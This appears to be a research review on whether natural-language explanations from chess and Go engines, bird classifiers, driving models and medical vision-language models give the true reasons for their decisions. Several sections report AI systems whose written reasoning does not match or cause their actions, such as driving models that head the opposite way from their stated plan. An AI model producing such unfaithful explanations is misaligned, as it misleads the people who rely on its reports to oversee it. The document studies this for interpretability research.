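*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures what a language model loses when it receives an engine's assessment only in words. The paper's system, LLAMIA, connects Leela to Qwen3, an open language model. While writing, the language model can request Leela's assessment of the current position or of one that a candidate move would create. It receives a short text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values, along with 32 extra tokens that are not words. A small network calculates these tokens from Leela's hidden state at the second-to-last layer, and the language model processes them alongside its ordinary tokens.

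A second version, LLAMIA-Verb, had the same training but received only the text. The researchers call the resulting gap in performance the verbalization debt. With the largest language model they used, LLAMIA predicted human players' moves 53% of the time and LLAMIA-Verb 45%. When the two versions ranked puzzles by how interesting people would find them, LLAMIA's rankings correlated with users' votes at 0.52 and LLAMIA-Verb's at only 0.08.

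Two controls show that the improvement comes from the content of Leela's hidden state. When the 32 slots held an encoding of the raw board instead of Leela's state, the correlation for interesting puzzles was again 0.08. Shuffling Leela's tokens pushed performance back toward that of LLAMIA-Verb. This is stronger evidence that the text depends on the program's internals than earlier commentary systems provided.

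But the debt is measured relative to one summary of about 150 tokens. Harini S I and colleagues argue that some of what Leela represents, such as its full set of move probabilities, has no faithful equivalent in text. Those probabilities are ordinary numbers, though, and a longer message could list them all. The debt persisted with larger language models, but a larger model still can't recover what the short summary leaves out. The result shows that brief summaries lose useful information, but it doesn't show that words can't express that information.

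LLAMIA scored 0.75 for commentary and LLAMIA-Verb scored 0.40. A language model assigned these scores, and the same kind of score was the reward in training, so part of the gap may come from LLAMIA having been trained to score well on this measure. In a separate study with 12 skilled players, 72% of 180 judgments favoured LLAMIA's commentary, with a larger advantage for insight than for accuracy. The commentary is on other players' games, so it doesn't explain moves that LLAMIA chose.

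### QUEEN

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduced QUEEN, which chooses a move and explains it in the same output. QUEEN combines Leela with SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and little knowledge of chess.

At each of its 15 layers, Leela holds a list of 1,024 numbers for every square of the board. QUEEN passes these lists to the language model through cross-attention. For each token, an added block works out how relevant each square is and combines the squares' information accordingly. It then updates the language model's hidden state:

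new state = old state + tanh(α) × information from Leela

Training starts with α at zero, so the blocks have no effect at first and their influence grows gradually. Leela's early layers feed into early layers of the language model, and its later layers into later ones. Each generated word can therefore depend on how Leela represents the position at several stages of its processing.

To teach the language model to use this connection, the researchers generated questions whose answers a program could check. The questions came in four stages:

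- The current board, such as which pieces are on the g-file.
- The moves available now, such as which pieces can give check.
- The board after a given sequence of one to eight moves.
- The moves and attacks available in that future position.

Leela and the language model stayed fixed, and only the connection and some new tokens for squares and pieces changed. Accuracy reached 96% in the last stage and about 99% or more in the others.

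All these answers follow from the position and the rules of chess. None of the questions is about which move Leela rates highest, or why. The curriculum therefore trains the language model to recover facts about the board from Leela's hidden states, but not to describe how Leela selects a move.

#### Search and distillation

The language model also needed examples of explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote them for 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 that recommended legal and reasonable moves. After training on these, QUEEN had an estimated rating of 1782 on the Elo scale for chess strength. The researchers then repeated the following procedure seven times, starting each time from about 400,000 positions:

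1. QUEEN analyses a position and lists three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst.
2. QUEEN analyses the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position, up to a limit.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
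5. Stockfish compares the new main line of play with QUEEN's original one at the first move where they differ. If the new line passes, the explanation becomes training data for the next version.

The merged explanation recommends the move whose resulting position has the lowest evaluation for the opponent. If QUEEN evaluates the three resulting positions at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 for the opponent, the explanation recommends the move leading to the first. Qwen's instructions require it to keep this choice even if the prose makes another move sound better. In the training data, then, the move is chosen by comparing evaluations, and a second model assembles reasons to fit. Those reasons come from analyses of the resulting positions, but no step checks whether they account for the difference between the evaluations.

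The procedure greatly improved QUEEN's playing strength, raising its rating from 1782 to 2697, with one drop along the way. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. The median grandmaster's rating on the same scale is 2730. Each model played only 32 games, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

#### What Leela contributes

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version without Leela, which received a written list of the pieces and their squares. Before the seven rounds, this version was rated 514 and the full system 1782. A version that had Leela but skipped the questions was also rated 514. An older chess language model that lost all 32 of its games has the same rating, so 514 probably just means that a model lost every game.

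The test on 1,000 puzzles is more informative. The full system's first move avoided a mistake in 73.9% of them, compared with 9.7% without Leela and 1.3% without the questions. QUEEN's moves clearly depend on its access to Leela's hidden states, but this doesn't show that the reasons in its prose depend on those states in the same way.

The prose is much weaker than the play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but 2.76 for conceptual coherence, which measures whether terms such as "fork" and "outpost" fit the position. A coherence score of 3 means an analysis is generally correct but has serious errors of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, which may be generous, but it also gave Gemini's 3.30. In one sample, QUEEN's text describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

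The training procedure explains this weakness. Stockfish filters out bad moves and lines, but no step removes false descriptions. If one of the three analyses wrongly describes a move as a fork, Qwen may copy the claim into the merged explanation, and the next version of QUEEN learns from it.

#### Whose decision does the text explain?

QUEEN's text explains its own move, which often differs from Leela's. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN was copying Leela's move and making up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time and a move outside Leela's top five 14.7% of the time. QUEEN is therefore not simply copying Leela, though the two probably agree more often in positions with only one good move.

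The text therefore gives reasons for a move other than Leela's first choice in over half of these positions. Anyone who read it as an account of Leela's decision in those cases would be wrong about which move Leela chose and why.

Disagreement with Leela can't show whether the text is true of QUEEN's own decision. QUEEN writes its analysis before the line that formally states its move, so the analysis could influence the choice, as a chain of thought can. In the sample outputs, however, the analysis names the best move first and discusses the alternatives afterward. The finished program runs no explicit search when it writes this discussion, though the text reads like a record of one. The explicit search took place during training. QUEEN may do something similar to search within its forward passes, but establishing that would take interventions.

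One variant of QUEEN took its first examples from templates that put Stockfish's hand-written evaluation terms into words, instead of from GPT-5.6 Sol. It played at least as well as the original at the same stage of training, with a rating of 2497 after three rounds against the original's 2346. In one sample position, both versions recommend moving the queen to c2. The original's explanation is that this supports the centre and prepares to connect the rooks, and its main line continues with a rook move to the d-file. The variant's explanation is that the move supports a pawn advance and avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early. The two programs may have had different reasons for the same move, or they may only have learned to write about it differently.

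## Do explanations of game moves give the reasons the move was chosen?

The two versions of QUEEN gave different reasons for the same queen move. Finding out which reason, if either, was the real one requires evidence about the program's internals that doesn't come from the text. Researchers have collected quite a lot of this evidence for chess and Go, although most of them were not studying commentary.

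### What researchers know about the internals

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in its hidden states. They fitted linear probes for Stockfish's evaluation terms and for 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. As controls, they tried to read the same concepts from the raw input, and to read random numbers from the hidden states. Many concepts were easier to read from the hidden states than from the input, so the network had partly computed them.

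A comment that mentions king safety therefore uses a concept that such a network may well represent. But McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the comment could still give the wrong reason for a move.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, tried something similar for Go with human reviewers' vocabulary. They collected about 10,000 games with comments and trained probes to predict, from a network's hidden state, whether the comment on a position contained a given term. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment has the term above one whose comment lacks it, so guessing gives 0.5. In a network trained by self-play, the probes scored 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner), 0.86 for "ko" (a repeating capture) and 0.73 for "atari" (a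 threat to capture). Results were similar for a network trained to imitate other players' games. In both networks, simple board patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the reviewers' terms in the later layers.

However, Tomlin and colleagues included the ordinary word "opponents" as a control, and it scored 0.89, presumably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position. A probe can evidently predict that a commentator will use a word even when the network represents nothing like the word's meaning.

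Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people may not have yet. AlphaZero normally searches through possible continuations before moving. For a given position, they took the line it preferred and some worse lines from the same search, then looked for a sparse vector v satisfying

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the hidden state along the preferred line and z⁻ the one along a worse line. They kept a vector only if example positions could teach the concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of them. A further filter removed vectors that fitted the patterns in human games as well as those in AlphaZero's. Four top grandmasters studied examples of the remaining concepts and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

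The method assumes that AlphaZero preferred a line *because* of the concept, but a pattern that merely accompanies strong play would also satisfy the inequality. Schut and colleagues report better evidence that the concept affects the choice: amplifying its vector in the hidden state shifted AlphaZero's moves toward that concept. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, so there was no written explanation to check.

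### Look-ahead in a single forward pass

Researchers have traced part of the computation behind particular moves by Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without external search, so each position gets one forward pass. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the later rook move, the network's internal state for h4 should affect that choice before any rook has moved there.

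This can be tested because Leela holds a separate hidden state for each square. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then copied one square's hidden state from the altered run into the original run. They measured the log odds of the correct move, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p.

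Over about 22,500 puzzles, copying the layer 10 state of the square where the player's second move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found a single attention weight that controls how much information passes from the second move's square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

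So a comment like "the knight sacrifice works because the rook will mate on h4" could accurately describe Leela's computation, at least for hard puzzles that Leela solves. This wasn't obvious beforehand, since a network might have learned only that sacrifices of this shape tend to work. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares lines. Their results therefore don't support a comment that Leela preferred the knight move to a bishop move *because* the bishop move allowed an escape.

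Leela can also work out a winning line and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the hidden states of each layer, which shows the move it would make if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68%. The look-ahead tests gave much the same results as on solved puzzles, so the look-ahead still seemed to work. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela rated its chance of winning higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

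The later layers seem to favour safety. Sandmann and colleagues took Stockfish's formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats, and calculated which direction in the hidden state would make Leela's moves score better on each. They then pushed the state the opposite way. Making Leela less inclined to reduce the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, while pushing in random directions recovered far fewer. But in a general set of puzzles, the same push also led Leela to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved. The push may partly just make Leela more likely to play risky moves, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects these choices, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how often that preference caused the original mistake.

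### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose Leela plays a quiet rook move in one of these puzzles, and a commentator writes, "The rook move keeps the king safe." There are at least four things to ask about this sentence:

- **Good play:** Does it support a good move, or pick out something that really makes a position better?
- **Usefulness:** Does a player who reads it play better?
- **Consistency:** Does it fit the move that the program chose better than it fits the alternatives?
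- **Truth about the hidden states:** Did a representation of king safety inside Leela lead it to choose the rook move?

The rook move throws away a win, so the sentence supports bad play and would probably mislead a student. But it fits the move and might also give Leela's actual reason for choosing it. A fuller explanation would be that Leela's earlier layers favoured a winning sacrifice and its last layers switched to something safer. Nobody could learn that from the board, and a commentator who had learned to justify good moves would be unlikely to write it.

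Three studies from 2026 test explanations for the properties other than truth about the hidden states.

### Consistency with the choice

Parfenova's main test measures whether a reader can work out a model's move from its explanation. She gave 200 endgame puzzles to six language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Kimi, and asked for brief, calculating or teaching explanations. She ran the detailed tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is bad at chess, with about half its moves legal and 8% correct. She removed direct mentions of the move from each explanation, then asked a language model to infer the move from the board and the remaining text.

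When GPT-4.1-mini also did the guessing, it recovered the explained move 38% to 40% of the time and the puzzle's correct move only 6% to 9%. The higher rate may overstate consistency, because GPT-4.1-mini was guessing its own moves and might have chosen many of them again without any explanation. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered only 6% to 10%.

For those two models, Parfenova also measured how often they guessed the move from the board alone, using 50 of the puzzles:

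| What the guesser received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The gain from a masked explanation is small enough to be chance. Both models often failed to name any move, which counts as a miss, but leaving out those cases doesn't change the pattern. Almost all the recoverable information was in the words that named the move. Masking may remove too much, because "the king must reach the pawn first" reveals the move and may also be the whole reason for it. Still, a reader could learn little from these explanations about why GPT-4.1-mini chose one move over another.

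Irrelevant explanations also affected the models that read them. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B score every legal move, and the correct one was among its top three in 42% of the puzzles. Adding a brief explanation from a different puzzle lowered this to 26%. An explanation can therefore change a model's choice even when it is about another position, so its influence is not evidence that it gives the reasons a move was chosen.

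### Usefulness to a player

An explanation can also help someone play like the engine. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), a language model describes a strategy from Stockfish, and a player tries to follow the description in a puzzle. The strategy is a tree of moves, with Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns.

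Testing only the most likely line would miss gaps in the description. A plan for noughts and crosses can hold a draw against an opponent who starts in the centre but lose to one who starts in a corner. Cui and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish supplies three strong replies, and the player answers each one.
3. The test continues from whichever reply the player handled worst, until the puzzle ends.
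4. Stockfish evaluates the final position as c hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers convert to a chance of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

They ran this on 100 puzzles with two OpenAI models as players, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In the results below, o3 wrote all the prose.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
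| Prose written from the concept words | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Prose written from the strategy tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same prose after o3 criticised and revised it | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The strategy tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's best moves (upper reference) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Prose based on the tree closed about three quarters of the gap between o3's unaided play and Stockfish's, and the raw tree closed about nine tenths. Revising the prose removed the difference between the two, but when gpt-oss-120b wrote and revised the prose, revision made it worse. Concept words didn't improve o3's play. They improved gpt-oss-120b's play somewhat, and prose based on them improved it more, partly because o3 had added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess rather than from the engine's strategy.

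Thirty students also tried puzzles from a chess manual. They averaged 0.437 without a description, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the manual's solutions. When the opponent played only the main line, they averaged 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the manual's solutions. These differences are small compared with the variation between players, but they are consistent with o3 describing the main line well and the side lines less well.

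Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the strategy well enough for a player to choose the intended moves. That is a reasonable goal for teaching, but a description can meet it without explaining why Stockfish recommends those moves. The raw tree doesn't record the reasons either, because the researchers built it by querying Stockfish about one position after another, which leaves out most of the search behind the first move.

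### Ideas that go with good positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test whether the idea in an explanation applies beyond the example it was written for. They take an engine's best move and a weaker alternative and use Stockfish to generate plausible continuations of each. They then give a language model four positions that follow the best move and four that follow the alternative. The model proposes motifs, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", written as short programs that return true or false for any position.

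The test uses 24 new positions in three groups of eight. A good motif should be true of positions that keep the best move's advantage and false of positions that follow the alternative. It should also be false of "nearby negatives", which begin with the best move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. The generalization score is the motif's lowest accuracy across the three groups. The pawn on d6 separates the first two groups, but it is still there after the later mistake, so the motif scores badly.

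Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, averaged 3.1% over 100 starting positions when simply asked for motifs, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%. Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a language model build a library of motifs first:

1. The model proposes a motif, which the method runs on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions.
2. The motif enters the library if it is true more often in the winning positions, by more than one percentage point, and doesn't overlap too much with a better one.
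3. The model gets feedback and tries again, for 100 rounds.
4. To explain a move, the method selects motifs that are common in winning positions and fit the examples for that move. A language model then puts them into words.

BinProp raised the scores of all eight models tested. Fable 5's rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 20.5%. The method also worked for Go.

If a motif's answer for each position were random, it would average 50% on each group, and the lowest of its three results would average about 35%. Simple prompting scores far below this because a motif about one pawn or queen tends to be right about an entire group or wrong about all of it. The rise to 29.6%, which is still below 35%, therefore shows that BinProp avoids many of these brittle motifs, but not that it finds the right ones.

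Other evidence gives the motifs some support. Sets of motifs with higher scores better predicted which of two continuations Stockfish would prefer (correlation 0.66). Fifteen titled players chose BinProp's explanations over those from simple prompting 59.9% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. However, in a comparison on four of the models, picking randomly among the motifs that fitted the examples scored about as well as using BinProp's ranking. The method may find sensible general ideas without identifying the one that matters most for a particular move.

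Press and Golubev also ran earlier methods on their test, using Fable 5. Concept-guided commentary scored 5.1%, and plans written by Cui and colleagues' method scored 2.4%, below simple prompting. The same kind of plan had greatly improved o3's play. The test may be unfair to plans because it turns them into true-or-false statements about positions. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to use a score for one property as evidence of another.

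Press and Golubev acknowledge that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but none of its internal states. Another engine that gave the same moves and evaluations would get the same explanations, even if it worked completely differently.

### A test of truth about the hidden states

The experiments on Leela's internals involved no commentary, and none of these three studies of explanations intervened on an engine's hidden states. LLAMIA's controls came closer, because shuffling the tokens from Leela made LLAMIA's output worse. This shows that the output depended on Leela's states, but not that any stated reason was true.

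Sandmann and colleagues' method could supply the missing half. Suppose a commentary system reads Leela's hidden states and explains Leela's own moves. Researchers could collect positions where it gives king safety as the reason, and similar positions where it gives a different reason. They would then:

1. Find a direction for king safety in Leela's hidden states, using other positions.
2. Weaken that direction without changing the board, and measure how much the log odds of Leela's chosen move fall.
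3. Repeat this with random directions of the same size, and with directions for concepts that the commentary didn't mention.
4. Compare the results for the two groups of positions.

If the log odds fell by 1.2 where the commentary gave king safety as the reason and by 0.2 elsewhere, the commentary would be a good guide to what Leela's choices depended on. If they fell by 1.2 in both groups, Leela's choices would depend on king safety in general, but the commentary would not identify the moves for which it mattered more. A commentator that sees only the board should take the same test, because it might guess the right cases equally well.

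The researchers should also check that the commentary changes when the hidden states do. The puzzles in which Leela drops a winning sacrifice would be ideal for this, because setting Jenner and colleagues' attention weight to zero often weakens Leela's support for the sacrifice without changing the board. If the commentary had described the sacrifice as a move Leela nearly chose, it should then do so less often. If the commentary stays the same, the system might be working out the sacrifice from the board or reading it from layers before the change, as QUEEN could because it receives all 15 layers.

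A negative result would be hard to interpret, because Stockfish's formula for king safety may not match whatever Leela represents, and Leela may have another way to arrive at the same move. QUEEN chooses its own moves, so researchers would also have to intervene on the language model. Changing Leela's states alone would not show how QUEEN used them.

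## What has been found for image, driving and medical systems?

Few of the chess studies tested whether a stated reason affected the move. Such tests are easier with image and driving systems. If a system says it identified a bird by its red eye, researchers can look for the eye in the photograph or edit it out. If a driving system writes that it will move left, they can compare that statement with the path it chooses.

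### Justifying a bird's species

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names a bird's species and justifies the answer. It might write that a bird is a western grebe because it has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". A classifier first chooses among 200 species. A text generator then receives the chosen species and the classifier's hidden state for the image. Its training had two goals:

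- The sentence should match descriptions that people had written of the same photograph.
- A separate program that reads only the sentence should be able to work out the species.

The second goal rewards the generator for mentioning features typical of the species, even if they aren't visible in the photograph. When the researchers gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, it mentioned colours that weren't in the photograph.

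Because the generator receives the classifier's hidden state, its text can depend on the classifier's internals. But neither goal concerns how the classifier chose the species, so the sentence could mention a "red eye" even if the eye had no effect on the choice. Hendricks and colleagues called their sentences justifications, which show that the visible evidence fits the answer, and distinguished them from introspective explanations, which describe how the system reached that answer.

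The follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), dealt with the absent features. The new system generates 100 candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and uses a separate model to find the image region that best matches each phrase. A "phrase-critic" then scores how well the whole sentence fits the image, and the system outputs the best-scoring sentence that is reasonably fluent. Human judges found every phrase correct in 62% of the chosen sentences, compared with 52% for the original generator. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures, 60% and 51%.)

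The critic compares sentences with the photograph, not with the classifier's decision. In one failure, it accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit. If the classifier had made the same mistake, "red beak" would explain its answer better than a correct description would, but a more accurate critic would remove the phrase.

### Looking at the same part of the road

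Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the text to the decision itself. Their controller, a network that learned from recordings of human drivers, takes dashcam images and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It divides each image into 240 regions and gives each an attention weight, as HEX-RL does with its stored facts. A second network writes sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red". The researchers compared three versions of it:

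- **Strong alignment:** the text network receives the image as the controller has already weighted it.
- **Weak alignment:** the text network has its own attention weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. The penalty is λ Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/eᵢ), where cᵢ is the controller's weight on region i, eᵢ is the text network's, and λ sets the strength. It is zero when the weights match.
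- **Rationalization:** the text network has its own weights and no penalty. As with the Frogger explanations, nothing ties its reasons to the program's.

All three also receive the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues call the text from the two aligned versions introspective.

The researchers scored each explanation by its similarity to one a person had written for the same clip. Weak alignment scored 69.5, strong alignment 66.1 and rationalization 62.0. For comparison, two people's explanations of the same event scored 97 against each other, and randomly paired explanations scored 28. However, the two best scores came from a controller the researchers had also trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Without that change, weak alignment scored 64.2 and strong alignment 62.2, so alignment alone helped very little.

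Human judges rated explanations of 250 clips and accepted 66.0% of those produced with weak alignment, 62.4% of those produced with strong alignment and 64.0% of the rationalizations. Each alignment method differed from the rationalizations by only four or five clips, which could easily be chance. Even a large gap would mainly have shown that some explanations were more plausible, because the people who wrote the reference explanations had only watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can collect true explanations of what the controller was doing.

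Alignment sometimes brought the text closer to what the controller gave weight to. In one clip, the controller gave weight to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions mentioned a slow car in front, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right.

But shared attention is weak evidence of a shared reason. Suppose both networks give most of their weight to a region that contains a red traffic light and the brake lights of the car ahead. The controller might be slowing for the car while the text gives the traffic light as the reason. The region might also have no effect on the controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and mention an earlier method that discards regions with no effect on the output. That method removed about 60% of the heavily weighted pixels. They left its use to future work.

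### Sharing an input in text tasks

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) asked a similar question about T5, a language model they trained to output an answer and a reason together. Asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and wrote a sentence to justify it.

The first test added random noise to the numbers that encode the input. If one process produces both the answer and the reason, both should fail at about the same level of noise, and they did. On one set of questions, both were stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down at about 20.

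The second test estimated which input words mattered most for the answer, masked them, and retrained the model. The quality of the reasons fell more than it did after masking random words. Masking the words that mattered most for the reasons also reduced the accuracy of the answers.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test seems especially easy to pass. At a noise variance of 20, the model wrote phrases like "a hamburger is a hamburger", and noise that severe would probably disrupt two unrelated processes at once. As with attention, the answer and the reason can also depend on the same words in different ways.

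### Driving models that write before they act

Newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, write their reasoning before outputting a path. The reasoning can therefore influence the path, so researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the path changes.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same model with different information. "Vehicle data" below means the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal, all supplied as text. The score, out of 100, rates the planned path over three seconds.

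| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images and vehicle data | 92.58 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.56 |

Replacing the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene left the score at 92.39. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded recent path. In every sample they inspected, the model then planned to go the opposite way, while its reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

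Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. This conclusion is convincing for these models on this test. But a model with no images gets the highest score in the table, so a model must be able to pass most of the test by continuing the car's recent motion. The test is therefore weak evidence about situations in which a driver has to notice something.

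In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four models without retraining them. They edited each model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured the average distance between the new path and the original. They subtracted the distance that a paraphrase caused, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

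Changing the meaning of the text had the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA. Rewriting its decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is 19% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. In ORION, the same kind of rewrite had no more effect than a paraphrase, although deleting the text moved the path 0.18 metres. ORION's path seems to depend more on having some text than on what the text means.

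A small effect isn't necessarily a fault. If the cameras still show a truck on the right, a good driving model *should* resist a sentence telling it to go right. And a description of a decision can be true even if it had no part in causing it. Manalu and colleagues therefore also compared each model's unedited reasoning with its own path, in scenes where the reasoning committed to left or right:

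| Model | Path went the stated way | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the car's actual direction no better than chance. This may be partly due to how direction was measured, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right could still end up on the right. Still, Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in the meaning of its reasoning, even though its reasoning was the worst guide to its direction. AutoVLA responded less to most changes in meaning but usually went in the direction it had stated. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the text affects an action and whether it describes the action correctly.

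#### Removing the stated cause

In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

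*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that traces left by image-editing programs may change a model's answer. Manalu and colleagues reduced this risk by having people rate three editing programs and discarding edits that left traces, such as the glow of a removed car's tail light. In tests on ordinary photographs, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) found that the choice of editing program made little difference to the scores.

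#### Better reasoning, worse match

A model that correctly identifies what matters in a scene may not act on it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects affected the car's behaviour. For example, a green light might cause the car to proceed at a junction, while a parked van has no effect. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths they planned for altered scenes.

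Training can even widen the gap between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that rewarding only the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another AI model, raised the reasoning score but made the reasoning match the car's actions less well than before. One would expect this if the reward is for plausibility.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes a different source of training text, a rule-based planner. The planner chooses a path and records the constraints and safety checks that led to it, and a program turns this record into the reasoning that the driving model learns to write. This reasoning accurately describes how the planner chose the path, but the driving model could still find the path in some other way, just as Claude learned to give the schoolbook explanation of addition but adds by a different method.

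### Medical images

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) edited the reasoning of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, as they answered questions about radiology images. Each edit changed one clinical detail, such as whether a mass was present, and the model then continued from the edited text to an answer. When the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead changed at most 3.3% of answers.

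The answers in these cases clearly depend on the text, much more than the driving models' paths did. But many of the edits nearly state the answer. If the question is whether there is a mass, and the edited reasoning says there isn't, the model only has to repeat that. Edits about whether something was present had a large effect (86.0% and 74.3%), while edits that swapped left and right had a smaller effect (17.2% and 47.4%, from only 29 and 38 cases).

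A model might settle on an answer before it writes anything and still follow an edited text that contradicts it, so Bhowal and colleagues go too far when they argue that someone who reads the reasoning is reading what produced the answer. When they presented the edited text as outside evidence, the models changed their answers more often with a plain grey image than with the real one (38.7% versus 36.3% for LLaVA-Med, and 68.3% versus 55.9% for MedGemma). So the real image gave the models only limited protection against a false statement.

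A better test would remove one finding from the scan and check whether both the explanation and the answer change. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), chest X-rays are so far the only kind of medical image with both the public editing models and expert annotations that such tests need.

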